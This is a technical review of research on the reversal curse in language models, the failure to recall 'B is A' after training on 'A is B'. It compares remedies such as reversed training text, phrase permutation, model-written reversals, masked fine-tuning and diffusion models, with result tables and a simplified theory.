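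Across models, the accuracy of the fitted matrices explained 94 per cent of the variation in how well edits spread. That figure means less if most models either had the structure or lacked it, because two well-separated clusters can produce a strong correlation. The researchers also did not test whether removing the structure from a successful model stopped edits from spreading, so strong weight decay could have produced both the structure and the consistent edits. Edits spread best when made in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest, which would make sense if the early layers help to build it.

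### Why some models succeed

| Experiment | Share of facts or families in both orders | Names | Result on missing reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, arbitrary tokens | 70% | One token | Chance |
| Golovneva and colleagues | 50% | Two to five words | 0% |
| Lampinen and colleagues | 99% | Invented words | Close to 0% |
| Wang and Sun, no names | 63% | One vector each | MRR up to 0.975 |
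| Wang and Sun, ordinary model | 63% | Two tokens | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues, weak decay | 50% | Three words | Failure |
| Kim and colleagues, strong decay | 50% | Three words | Above 98% for some models |

The experiment with the highest share of facts in both orders failed, so that share does not determine the outcome. The total amount of data may matter more. Wang and Sun's scores without names tended to rise with the number of entities, and even their smallest data set had 2,500 in the first group, compared with the 280 in Zhu and colleagues' 140 pairs. Wang and Sun's test entities also appeared in several facts, usually as the subject of some and the object of others, whereas each test entity in the data of 200 pairs appeared in only one fact and one position. But the entities in Lampinen and colleagues' data also had many facts each, so having several facts per entity cannot be enough.

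Training from scratch is not enough either, because every failure in the table came from a model trained that way. It may also be unnecessary. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a preliminary experiment in which Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model, memorised 100 facts about mothers and then practised reversing 50 of them. It reversed the other 50 better when it had memorised the facts more thoroughly. The experiment covered only one relation, and nobody appears to have compared fine-tuning with training from scratch with everything else kept the same.

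Replacing single vectors with names makes a large difference in Wang and Sun's experiments, but it changes several things at once. The names are longer, they overlap, and the model has to write them. Length alone does not explain the failures, since Zhu and colleagues' models failed with one-token names and Kim and colleagues' models succeeded with three-word names. However, Kim and colleagues' task was easier because the question already contained the last two words of the answer. Model size has no clear effect within the range tested, which includes failures with 24 layers and a success with one.

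The evidence is clearest for weight decay, because Kim and colleagues varied it while keeping the data and architecture fixed. It may work because large weights let a model store each fact separately, while a penalty on them favours one structure that serves many facts. Low weight decay could help explain some of the failures. Wang and Sun's models with names used 0.25, Golovneva and colleagues used 0.03 for their biographies, and Lampinen and colleagues do not list a value. However, the threshold of 1.0 may differ with other data and learning rates, and Wang and Sun's models without names succeeded at 0.25.

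Kim and colleagues' data may also have made the rule easier to learn. They put each family's facts in one document and shuffled the order of the facts in 1,000 ways. A child's name therefore often came before the father's in the same document, even though the father came first in any sentence that named both. In most other experiments, the two names appeared together only in the trained order. Training also repeated each fact 20,000 times, and the training text covered only eight relations. Kim and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and did not look for the bilinear structure in large pretrained models. Their weight decay of 1.0 is far above the usual range, so even if such models have learned the rule for some relations, they probably did not learn it this way.

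## Which changes to the training text restore reverse recall?

Few models learn a reversal rule they can apply to stored facts. A more practical remedy is to keep next-token prediction and change the training text to present facts in the missing order. Researchers have reversed text mechanically, shuffled its phrases, and had language models write the reversed facts in ordinary English. The table applies each method to the sentence "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer", with slashes between segments.

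| Change | Resulting text |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase in the same order | Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| Token reversal (if "Pfeiffer" is two tokens) | eiffer Pf Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Word reversal | Pfeiffer Lee Mary of son the is Cruise Tom |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise |
| Random segment reversal | Lee Pfeiffer / of Mary / the son / Tom Cruise is |
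| Permutation of phrases | of Mary Lee Pfeiffer / Tom Cruise / is the son |
| Reversal written by a model | Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of Tom Cruise |

### Why rewording is not enough

The paraphrase in the first row further trains the model to predict the mother from the son, but not the son from the mother. In Allen-Zhu and Li's largest data sets, each biography had more than 15 billion possible versions, with different wordings and sentence orders. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero because every version still began with the person's name.

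A reordered sentence helps because it puts the target before the source, so the model has to predict "Tom" from text that contains his mother's name. As with the biographies, this works only if "Tom Cruise" has not already appeared in the same training example, since the model could otherwise copy the name. If copying gives "Tom" a probability of, say, 0.99, the gradient on that token's logit is −0.01, compared with almost −1 when the model assigns "Tom" a probability near 0.

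Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a similar effect explains one of their results. Splitting their training documents into single sentences consistently improved accuracy when the data stated facts in several ways, but sometimes reduced it without the added restatements. The model should therefore learn most from a reversed fact when that fact is a separate training example.

### Reversed copies of the text

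*Reverse training*, the method of Golovneva and colleagues, adds a reversed copy of every training text. The model reads these copies from left to right with the usual objective, as if they were in a second language. The four variants differ in what they keep intact:

- Token reversal keeps only single tokens.
- Word reversal keeps words.
- Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate neural network to find names, and keeps those too.
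- Random segment reversal cuts the text into pieces of between 1 and k tokens and puts a special marker between them. It makes new cuts each time the text comes up, so a name that one cut splits may stay whole the next time.

Reversing single tokens or words does little for long names. Reversing the text but keeping names intact raised accuracy to 100 per cent on the test with pairs of invented names, whether the names had two, three or five words. Reversing the order of random segments of up to five words did equally well. Segments of up to two words scored only 22.7 per cent on five-word names but 98.4 per cent on three-word names, so the segments did not always have to be as long as the name.

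On the biographies, a model trained with entity-preserving reversal gave the right full name 99 per cent of the time when given all six facts and 87.8 per cent of the time when given three. But when asked for only the last name, it scored 0.3 per cent, because the reversed text had trained it to start with the first name and it could not skip to the last. With word reversal, the model had done better on last names than on full names.

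The same researchers then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities. When the training facts put the name first and the model had to produce the name from the description, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0 per cent, entity-preserving reversal 89.7 per cent and random segments 99 per cent. When the facts put the description first and the model had to produce the description from the name, the scores were 4, 6 and 70 per cent. A description is mostly ordinary words, so entity-preserving reversal scrambles it and the model is never trained to write it from the beginning. In a smaller model, lengthening the random segments from at most 5 tokens to at most 25 raised accuracy on descriptions from 10.7 to 70.7 per cent. The reversal must therefore keep the text that the model has to produce intact.

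### Reverse training from the start

Golovneva and colleagues also pretrained models with 1.4 billion weights on real text. Reverse training used one trillion tokens forwards and the same trillion in reverse. For comparison, they trained a *data-matched* ordinary model once on that trillion, and a *compute-matched* one on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, which gave it twice as much original text as the reverse-trained models. The table gives the percentage of questions about celebrities and their parents for which at least one of ten answers was right, and the average score on nine standard benchmarks.

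| Pretraining | Name the parent | Name the celebrity | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 3.9 | 3.9 | 49.4 |
| Ordinary, data-matched | 2.7 | 3.2 | 47.5 |
| Token reversal | 3.8 | 3.9 | 48.1 |
| Word reversal, with names kept whole in 5% of the data | 3.8 | 10.4 | 47.6 |
| Random segments of up to 25 tokens | 4.5 | 6.6 | 48.8 |

Detecting names took so many resources that the researchers did it for only 5 per cent of the data. The resulting model still named the celebrity more than twice as often as the compute-matched one. The researchers did not pretrain a model on word reversal alone, so the contribution of that 5 per cent is unclear. The model failed on nearly 90 per cent of the questions after ten tries, although its accuracy was still rising when training ended. The researchers' claim that reverse training minimised the reversal curse on real-world knowledge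 is therefore too strong.

The benchmark scores suggest that reversed text does little harm. Every reverse-trained model did at least as well as the data-matched model, but none did as well as the compute-matched one. Reversed copies could therefore help a developer running out of text, while one short of computing power would do slightly better with new text. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

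### Shuffled phrases

Guo and colleagues reorder the existing text instead of adding copies. Their method, *semantic-aware permutation training*, uses a second language model, Vicuna-13B, to cut each sentence into its smallest meaningful units without adding or deleting words. If Vicuna fails, the method cuts the sentence every two words. During training, the units appear in their original order, reversed, or randomly shuffled, each with a probability of one-third. Tags around the reversed and shuffled versions mark the change in order.

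The loss is the usual one, applied to the new order:

L = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(word t of unit i | all earlier units, earlier words of unit i)

The words within a unit keep their order, so the model learns to write a name from its beginning.

Guo and colleagues tested permutation on the wordings they had used to separate order from relation. The copy of LLaMA-7B trained on "A's father is B" had scored below 10 per cent when given the parent. With permutation, it scored about 95 per cent, and still at least 94 per cent when given the child. The copy trained on "B is A's father" improved in reverse from below 7 per cent to between 78 and 90 per cent, but its forward accuracy fell from 94–99 to 85–92 per cent. On Berglund and colleagues' instructions to answer particular questions, reverse accuracy rose from 3 to 87 per cent and forward accuracy fell from 100 to 90 per cent. Forward accuracy may have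 fallen because the model sees the original order only a third of the time.

Cutting sentences by meaning takes more effort than cutting them into fixed five-word pieces, and it does not always work better. On the instructions, reverse accuracy was 87 per cent with cuts by meaning and 52 per cent with five-word pieces. But when the model only had to produce the name of an invented celebrity, five-word pieces did slightly better (96.7 against 95.3 per cent).

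### Reversals written by a language model

A model can usually reverse a fact in its prompt, even though it cannot reverse one in its weights. Lampinen and colleagues used this ability to produce training data. They prompted a language model in two ways:

- The *local* prompt gave it one sentence at a time, with examples of rephrasing and reversal, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
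- The *global* prompt gave it the entire training set and asked for all the logical consequences of one document.

They then fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the original text together with the generated sentences. On the invented celebrities, reverse accuracy rose from near zero to nearly perfect, about as high as when the model had the whole data set in its prompt. The method also improved accuracy on comparisons between nonsense words and on the hierarchy of renamed animals and objects, and it helped a smaller version of Gemini too.

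This test did not require free recall. But the generated sentences are in ordinary English and put the description before the name, so the test question now follows the same order as the training text. A model trained on them should also be able to produce the name, as Berglund and colleagues' models did when the description came first.

Developers now use similar rewriting for *knowledge injection*, training a model on documents it has not seen, such as a company's manuals. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced EntiGraph, which lists the entities in a document and has a language model write about how they are related. This "rearranges" the existing facts into a form that is easier to learn, without adding new ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) uses the same approach for small, specialised collections of text, because ordinary further training on them is ineffective.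 *SPA* (2026) reports that a small, fixed set of well-designed prompts can match or outperform more complex methods.

Such rewriting can supply the missing order of a fact, but it doesn't guarantee it. Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *KItCAT*, used nine rewriting prompts, including one that retells a document from end to beginning and one that starts in the middle. However the sentences are arranged, a company's name can still come before its founder's in every one. The paper's test questions do not separate forward from reverse queries, so the results do not show how much these prompts help with reversal. *AFCS* (2026) describes a more systematic approach that extracts individual facts and then generates text for each. Requesting both orders for every fact would be a small step from there.

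*Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution* (2025) applies reverse training to a task other than factual recall, identifying which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. It uses reverse training because many of those links hold in both directions.

### Why asking for the reversal comes too late

Guo and colleagues also tested whether worked examples in the prompt could replace these changes to the training text. They wrote five examples for each combination of training sentence and question. For a model trained on "A's father is B" and asked who B's child is, the reasoning in each example followed the pattern "C's father is D. D is C's child." The model's accuracy on that question was 5.8 per cent with the examples and 6.2 per cent without them.

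The examples failed because the reasoning has to begin with the child's name, which is the answer to the question. They did help when the question used a different relation word but kept the trained order. On one such question, accuracy rose from 92.5 to 99.9 per cent.

Models trained to reason can sometimes answer reverse questions by proposing names and checking them, but only if they can produce the right name. In its test with invented celebrities, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* first trained the model to output random names from the data set. Otherwise, names that had only come first in training sentences would never have been prediction targets, and the model might never have proposed them.

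The reversed fact can be added during pretraining or fine-tuning, but practice questions seem to work better when the model trains on them alongside the facts. In Golovneva and colleagues' biography experiment, a model trained first on the entity-preserving text and then on the questions identified people from three facts 23.9 per cent of the time. Mixing the questions with the biographies from the start raised this to 87.8 per cent.

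### What the changes cost

| Method | Extra training text | Extra processing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-preserving reversal | One reversed copy | Detecting names | Scrambles long descriptions |
| Random segment reversal | One reversed copy | Almost none | Depends on segment length |
| Permutation of phrases | None | A language model cuts the sentences | Less practice in normal order |
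| Reversals written by a model | At least one sentence per fact | A language model writes them | Can add false statements |

Mechanically reversing a sentence can produce normal English with a different meaning, as when "Alice likes Bob" becomes "Bob likes Alice". Golovneva and colleagues argue that reversal does not turn a fact into a false one, because the model can detect from the syntax that the text is reversed. That is true of "Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise", but the syntax of "Bob likes Alice" gives no such sign. In a long document the surrounding text shows that the sentence is reversed, but in a short training example it might not. Kitouni and colleagues found the same ambiguity in chains of symbols and removed it by marking the reversed text, as Guo and colleagues do with their tags.

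A language model that writes reversals can avoid this mistake because it can take the meaning of the relation into account, but any mistakes it makes become training data. In their local prompt, Lampinen and colleagues tell the model to use only logic and language, which should discourage invented facts but doesn't rule them out.

Coda-Forno and colleagues warn that changing the data may also distort the language statistics a model learns. Golovneva and colleagues' benchmark scores are reassuring, but the benchmarks mostly test whether a model can choose the correct answer, and a model could do well on them and still write less naturally.

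Generating more training text takes more computation. Pulivarthi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on documents about 24 invented companies. They estimate that training with many paraphrases took 9.9 times as much computation as training on the originals alone, and training with EntiGraph 14.8 times as much. Accuracy rose from 13.6 per cent to 27.4 per cent with paraphrases and 36.1 per cent with EntiGraph. The computation estimates are probably too high, because they count all 120 billion weights of the model that wrote the text, which uses only about 5 billion for each token. Adding one reversed sentence per fact would require far less text than either method.

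The same team proposes an alternative that needs less computation. It replaces random words in the input but keeps the original words as prediction targets. This method reached 27.6 per cent with 1.5 times the computation of ordinary training. However, the text stays in its original order, so there is little reason to expect the method to help with reverse queries.

Generating text for a large corpus also takes a lot of work. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) describes generating roughly 4 billion words for each method it compares, which is still far less than the trillion tokens that Golovneva and colleagues reversed mechanically. Reversals written by a model are therefore best suited to selected documents, while reversing random segments is more practical for an entire pretraining corpus.

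### Do these methods teach reversal?

Golovneva and colleagues found that pretraining on reversed text did not teach their model to store new facts in both directions. They took the model pretrained on a trillion tokens of reversed text, with names kept whole in 5 per cent of it, and fine-tuned it on the invented celebrities in one order only. It scored 0 per cent on reverse queries that asked for a name and 0.3 per cent on those that asked for a description. When the fine-tuning text included entity-preserving reversals, the same pretrained model produced 78.3 per cent of the names.

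The successes of Guo and colleagues and of Lampinen and colleagues don't demonstrate a general rule either, because their training text included reordered versions of the tested facts, which supplied the reverse direction. The models did learn a general skill, using facts from scrambled text to answer questions in normal English.

Models can sometimes recall a fact in reverse even when the training text never states the reverse outright. Kim and colleagues found that some models trained from scratch on family relations could infer the reverse fact, and models trained with Ma and colleagues' identity sentences got about half of the reverse answers right. Both results needed unusual training conditions. The more reliable methods add a reversed version of each fact to the training text, so a developer who later adds a new fact to a reverse-trained model has to add its reversal as well.

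## Do models trained to fill in masked words escape the failure?

Masked training hides some of the words in the training text and has the model restore them. It leaves the text in its original order, whereas methods that reorder the text need a reversed version of every fact. Models trained with masking usually do far better on reverse queries than left-to-right models, though the size of the improvement varies widely between experiments. They seem to answer reverse queries by storing each fact twice.

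### What a masked model practises

A left-to-right model trained on the sentence "Ann employs Ben", with one token per word, learns to predict "employs" from "Ann" and "Ben" from "Ann employs". A masked model uses *bidirectional attention*, which has no causal mask, so the vector at a blank can depend on the words both before and after it.

A masked diffusion model draws a new masking rate between 0 and 1 for each example, then hides each token with that probability. Averaged over all rates, the sentence produces these exercises:

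| Text the model sees | Share of examples | Words to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ann employs Ben | 1/4 | None |
| Ann employs [blank] | 1/12 | Ben |
| Ann [blank] Ben | 1/12 | employs |
| [blank] employs Ben | 1/12 | Ann |
| Ann [blank] [blank] | 1/12 | employs, Ben |
| [blank] employs [blank] | 1/12 | Ann, Ben |
| [blank] [blank] Ben | 1/12 | Ann, employs |
| [blank] [blank] [blank] | 1/4 | All three |

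In a sixth of the examples, the model has to fill in "Ann" when "Ben" is visible. Left-to-right training on this sentence never includes that task. To answer a question, a diffusion model starts with blanks in place of the answer and fills them in over several steps.

But in the reverse query, "Ben works for [blank]", the blank comes after Ben instead of before. Jeon and colleagues pointed out that explanations based on the training objective alone don't account for this difference.

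### Blank filling and BICO

Lv and colleagues found early evidence that training models to fill in missing text helps. They used GLM, which can be trained with either ordinary next-token prediction or *blank infilling*, in which the model reads the text around a gap in both directions and then writes the missing part from left to right. They fine-tuned GLM on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, with the name before the description, and scored the answers by exact match.

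| Model | Training | Forward query | Reverse query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 2B | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM 2B | Blank infilling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM 10B | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM 10B | Blank infilling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama 7B | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 7B | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
| Llama 13B | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 13B | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The GLM rows are the most informative because the same pretrained model failed or succeeded depending on how Lv and colleagues fine-tuned it. Reverse scores can exceed forward ones because a name is easier to match exactly than a description.

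*BICO* is their method for giving Llama similar training. It removes the causal mask during fine-tuning and replaces 15 per cent of the tokens with a padding token that other positions ignore. The model predicts each hidden token from the position just before it, as in next-token prediction. Half of the training steps use the ordinary objective so that the model can still continue a text. After training, BICO restores the causal mask, and the model generates text from left to right as usual.

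Llama's attention depends on the distance between tokens, but Llama was originally trained to attend only to earlier ones. BICO therefore treats a token three places ahead as if it were three places behind. This may be part of why the method works, since a blank before a name then looks much like a blank after it. It could also make "Alice likes Bob" harder to tell from "Bob likes Alice", but a test with names and descriptions would not reveal such errors.

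Both blank infilling and BICO failed when the training sentence put the description first and the query gave the name. The models produced the exact description in at most 1.7 per cent of cases, although BICO made that description more probable. The strict scoring cannot fully explain this failure, because the same methods reproduced 63 to 72 per cent of the descriptions in the forward queries above.

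Lv and colleagues suggest that models treat a name as having many possible descriptions. For BICO, the low masking rate is a simpler explanation. At a rate of 15 per cent, the chance of masking every token of a ten-token description is about six in a billion, so the model almost never has to produce a whole description from the name in training.

BICO helped less on other tasks. Accuracy on reversed mathematics problems rose from 5.3 to 6.5 per cent. After BICO training on Chinese-to-English phrases, Llama translated 69 of 100 phrases correctly from English to Chinese, compared with 63 after ordinary training and 51 before any training.

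Wu, Yang and Wang (2023), in *Exploring the Reversal Curse and Other Deductive Logical Reasoning*, report an even higher score for BERT, about 99 per cent reverse accuracy on the same celebrities. This is weaker evidence about recall, because they turned the task into text classification, which never required BERT to produce a name.

### Masked fine-tuning of ordinary models

A left-to-right model can get similar practice without any change to its attention. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, put a copy of the text with random blanks in the prompt and train the model to write out the original. A short example would be

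[blank] employs Ben → Ann employs Ben

When the model predicts "Ann", the prompt already contains "Ben", so the causal mask does not hide it. The model still predicts the next token, but now it has to predict the source from the target. In this respect *masked fine-tuning* resembles training on reversed text, except that the words stay in their normal order and nobody has to identify the names.

Pan and colleagues compared Llama-3.1 8B with LLaDA, a masked diffusion model of the same size, on the invented celebrities, 100 invented biographies and 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. For reverse queries, the table gives the percentage of words in the correct answer that appeared in the response. Except in the second row, the models were trained on only one wording of each text.

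| Model and training | Celebrities, name first | Celebrities, description first | Biographies | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama, ordinary, with same-order paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 39.6 |
| Llama, with entity-preserving reversal | 12.5 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama, masked fine-tuning | 94.9 | 92.3 | 59.8 | 93.0 |
| LLaDA, masked diffusion | 91.3 | 79.0 | 69.6 | 77.8 |

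Paraphrases raised ordinary Llama's forward scores above 90 per cent on the celebrities and biographies, but barely improved the reverse scores. Masked fine-tuning worked in both directions. It also did well on facts that put the description first, where BICO had failed and Lin and colleagues' blank-filling models had done poorly.

The masking rate may explain the difference. Pan and colleagues drew it at random from between 5 and 95 per cent, which hides all of a ten-token description about 6 per cent of the time. Fixed rates of 50 and 75 per cent could work as well as random ones, unlike in Kitouni and colleagues' experiments on models trained from scratch. Pan and colleagues suggest that a pretrained diffusion model has already learned to fill in blanks at different rates and needs only one suitable rate to learn new facts.

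Two controls show that the model benefits only when it has to restore missing words. When random tokens replaced the masked text in the prompt, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When the prompt contained the full text with no blanks, the model could copy it and learned nothing.

The comparison with entity-preserving reversal is less reliable. Golovneva and colleagues reached 89.7 per cent with that method on celebrities with the name first, far above the 12.5 per cent that Pan and colleagues got. Pan and colleagues trained on a single wording of each fact, and even their forward scores were poor (64 per cent for facts with the name first and 11 per cent for those with the description first), so the model had apparently not learned many of the facts in either direction. All the scores also come from the checkpoint that did best on the test questions, which makes them somewhat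 too high.

Each training step of masked fine-tuning takes about twice as much computation, because the model processes the text twice. On the Wikipedia articles, this lengthened a step from 2.3 to 2.8 seconds.

### How practice before a name can help after it

Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with a simplified masked diffusion model that has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. It computes the logit of an answer A at the blank as

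logit of A = Σₖ αₖ Y(A, xₖ)

where αₖ is the attention weight on position k, xₖ is the token there, and Y(A, xₖ) is a learned number for how strongly that token supports the answer A. The token B then contributes

- α_fwd · Y(A, B) in "[blank] is B"
- α_rev · Y(A, B) in "B is [blank]"

Both use the same stored number, and only the attention to B differs. Training on the first text can therefore help with the second, as long as the blank still attends to B.

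The argument depends on how the model represents word order. With a *relative position encoding*, the distance between two tokens affects only the attention weight between them, so B provides the same evidence wherever it appears. An *absolute position encoding* adds a position vector to each token's embedding. The evidence from B therefore also depends on B's position in the sentence, and a single stored number no longer describes it.

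**Storage.** The first result is that a gradient step on "[blank] is B", with A as the answer, always raises Y(A, B) and lowers Y(C, B) for every other token C. Suppose there are four possible answers, all the stored numbers are zero, the attention to B is 0.5 and the step size is 1. Looking only at the numbers for B, the update is

change in Y(A, B) = 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375

change in Y(C, B) = −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125

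If the reverse query gives B an attention weight of 0.3, these changes raise the probability of A from 0.25 to about 0.28. In the table of logits for a left-to-right model, the same probability stayed at exactly 0.25.

**Attention.** The reverse query also has to attend to B. Jeon and colleagues study the attention score, the number that softmax turns into an attention weight, under two relative encodings. *ALiBi* adds a fixed amount to the score depending on distance. The forward and reverse scores then differ only by a constant, so their correlation across possible vectors is exactly 1. *RoPE*, which most current models use, rotates pairs of numbers by angles that depend on distance. For a blank at the same distance Δ on either side of B,

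expected correlation ≥ average of cos(2Δθ) over the pairs

where θ is the angle that a pair rotates per position. With standard settings, this lower bound is at least 0.337 for distances of up to 50 tokens.

The RoPE result requires the vector for the blank to follow a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. Within each rotated pair, the vector for B must also vary at least as much along the direction of the blank's vector as across it. Jeon and colleagues call this an idealisation that nobody has established for practical models. A positive correlation also does not guarantee that B receives much attention, because its share depends on the other words in the prompt too.

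**Loss.** The third result concerns all the stored numbers for B together. Let p_fwd and p_rev be the model's predicted probabilities for the two blanks, and e_A the one-hot vector of the right answer. After a small forward step of size η on these numbers,

change in reverse loss ≈ −η · α_fwd · α_rev · (p_fwd − e_A) · (p_rev − e_A)

The last two factors are vectors that are both negative at A and positive at every other token, so their dot product is always positive. The reverse loss therefore falls "to first order", an approximation that holds for a small enough step. The theorem leaves out changes to the attention weights and does not predict how accurate the model will become.

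### Testing the theory

Jeon and colleagues tested the theory on the letter sequences where their autoregressive toy model had scored zero in reverse. A one-layer masked diffusion model scored between 34 and 56 per cent, depending on the length of the sequence. They then changed only the position encoding:

| Sequence length | Absolute, reverse | RoPE, reverse | ALiBi, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
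| 10 | 11.5% | 43.1% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 27.8% | 55.7% | 99.5% |

Every version scored above 97 per cent in the trained order. Their scores in the reverse order ranked as the theory suggests, which makes this the best evidence for the theory.

However, the letter sequences contain no relation, so a model that swapped every pair would get a perfect score. In the simplified theory, Y(A, B) does not depend on the relation either, so "Ben" would support "Ann" just as strongly in "Ben employs [blank]" as in "Ben works for [blank]". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain how models learn inverse relations or when those models will over-reverse.

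Full-sized diffusion models also did much better in reverse than autoregressive ones. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA and Dream, another masked diffusion model, on facts in one order only. The last column gives the best reverse score among LLaMA-3.1 8B, Qwen-2.5 7B and Qwen-3.5 4B.

| Training data | LLaDA, forward | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, forward | Dream, reverse | Best autoregressive, reverse |
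|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent to child | 76.7 | 48.3 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 15.9 |
| Child to parent | 87.7 | 43.7 | 83.0 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| T-REx | 92.3 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 35.0 | 2.8 |

During training, the forward and reverse gradients pointed in broadly similar directions, and the right reverse answer became steadily more probable. Both results fit the theory, but also other explanations in which the two tasks share weights. A clear gap between forward and reverse remained. Dream's developers started from an autoregressive model, and Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream may have kept some of that model's left-to-right bias.

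### Diffusion models that still fail

He, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffER* that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. (They are a different team from the He and colleagues who studied rare names.) They trained LLaDA on 1,513 parent–child pairs and, separately, on 1,697 pairs of a company and its chief executive. Each time, they then trained it on one form of question and tested it on four forms. The last column shows results with their proposed fix, also called DiffER.

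| Question | Direction | LLaDA | With DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? (practised) | Forward | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Whose child is A? | Forward | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9% | 26.3% |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7% | 49.8% |
| Who is A's CEO? (practised) | Forward | 83.7% | 90.9% |
| Whose company is A? | Forward | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| What is B CEO of? | Reverse | 0.4% | 2.7% |
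| What is B's company? | Reverse | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The parent–child results are weak evidence of a problem with direction. The question "Whose child is A?" keeps the order used in training, but LLaDA did no better on it than on the reverse questions, so much of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording. The company results are much clearer, because rewording the question lowered the score by only 6 points, while reversing it left almost no correct answers.

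The training procedure probably contributed to this. LLaDA was first trained on the statements for three passes with random masking, which gave it some training in both directions. It was then trained on the questions and answers for 50 passes with only the answers masked. Most of its training was therefore in the forward direction alone, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

He and colleagues blame three other causes and propose a remedy for each:

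- *Fragmented names.* LLaDA sometimes got only part of a name right, as when it wrote "Charles Bhermerhorn" for "Charles Schermerhorn". Such errors made up 27 per cent of its mistakes. DiffER hides a whole name whenever random masking would hide any part of it, so the model cannot complete the name from the rest.
- *One-sided data.* The training text states facts in one order. DiffER adds reversed statements and questions for 200 pairs.
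- *Missing inverse relations.* The text does not say that "child" is the inverse of "parent". DiffER adds 200 examples such as "A's parent is B. Therefore, A is B's [blank]", where the model has to supply "child".

The analysis of names is convincing, but the fix raised reverse scores by only 1 to 3 points. The pairs with added reversals make up about 12 or 13 per cent of each data set, so if the test included them, memorisation alone could explain the whole gain. Each of the three changes alone raised the score on "Who is B's child?" by 1 to 2.5 points, and differences this small can't show which cause matters most.

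DiffER helped Dream about as little, raising its reverse accuracy from 21.3 to 23.7 per cent. The paper's claim that the method effectively mitigates the reversal curse is therefore too strong. Its results do show that a bidirectional network can still fail badly after mostly one-directional training.

### One fact or two entries?

A model that answers in both directions might have stored one fact that it can retrieve in either direction, or two separate entries, one for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities using a BERT-style masked model and the masked fine-tuning method of Pan and colleagues.

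They trained small models from scratch on an artificial data set of three-token facts. They used the pretrained models BERT-Large and Gemma-3 4B for comparisons between nonsense words and for the invented celebrities. The training data included many facts in both directions, but it included the test facts only in the forward direction. The table shows reverse accuracy on the test facts.

| Data | Masked model | Masked fine-tuning | Source never hidden |
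|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The 45 per cent for masked fine-tuning is about half the figure Pan and colleagues reported on the celebrities. The two teams used different models and scoring, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

BERT's success is also surprising because it uses absolute position encodings, which transferred poorly in Jeon and colleagues' experiment, and a fixed masking rate of 15 per cent, which failed in Kitouni and colleagues' experiment. Pretraining and the other facts given in both directions may have made up for this.

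The last column is the strongest evidence for separate entries. In those runs, the models practised recovering the target and the relation but never the source. If they had stored a single fact readable from both ends, forward practice should have made the source available too, but it did not. The models may instead have been unable to produce names they had never had to predict. This could explain the results for the celebrities, but it is less likely for the three-token facts, where the same entities appear in many facts.

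Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked model without ever hiding the *target*. The model could not answer even the forward query, although it had seen the target in every training example, because it had learned to use the target to predict other words but had not learned to produce it.

The masked model also needed training in predicting the target before it could reliably reverse the three-token facts. Jeon and colleagues' theory does not predict this need. Masked fine-tuning worked to some extent without such training.

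The models used the relation as well as the name when answering. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", they never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than, so they had learned more than that the two names belong together. The one-layer theory leaves out the relation.

### Comparing the two directions inside the model

Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked for a shared fact in the feed-forward layers, by comparing the activation patterns for forward and reverse queries. They measured the *cosine distance*:

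distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

This is 0 when two patterns u and v point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and in the masked model they were about as far apart as the patterns for unrelated facts.

Two distant patterns could still have a systematic connection. The model might reverse any fact by adding roughly the same vector. To look for this, the researchers calculated two kinds of difference:

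difference to the reverse = pattern(A to B) − pattern(B to A)

difference to another fact = pattern(fact 1) − pattern(fact 2)

They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. If reversal were a fixed step, the probe should succeed. With masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a fact's reverse from an unrelated fact. With the masked model, it mainly confused the reverse with other facts about the same source.

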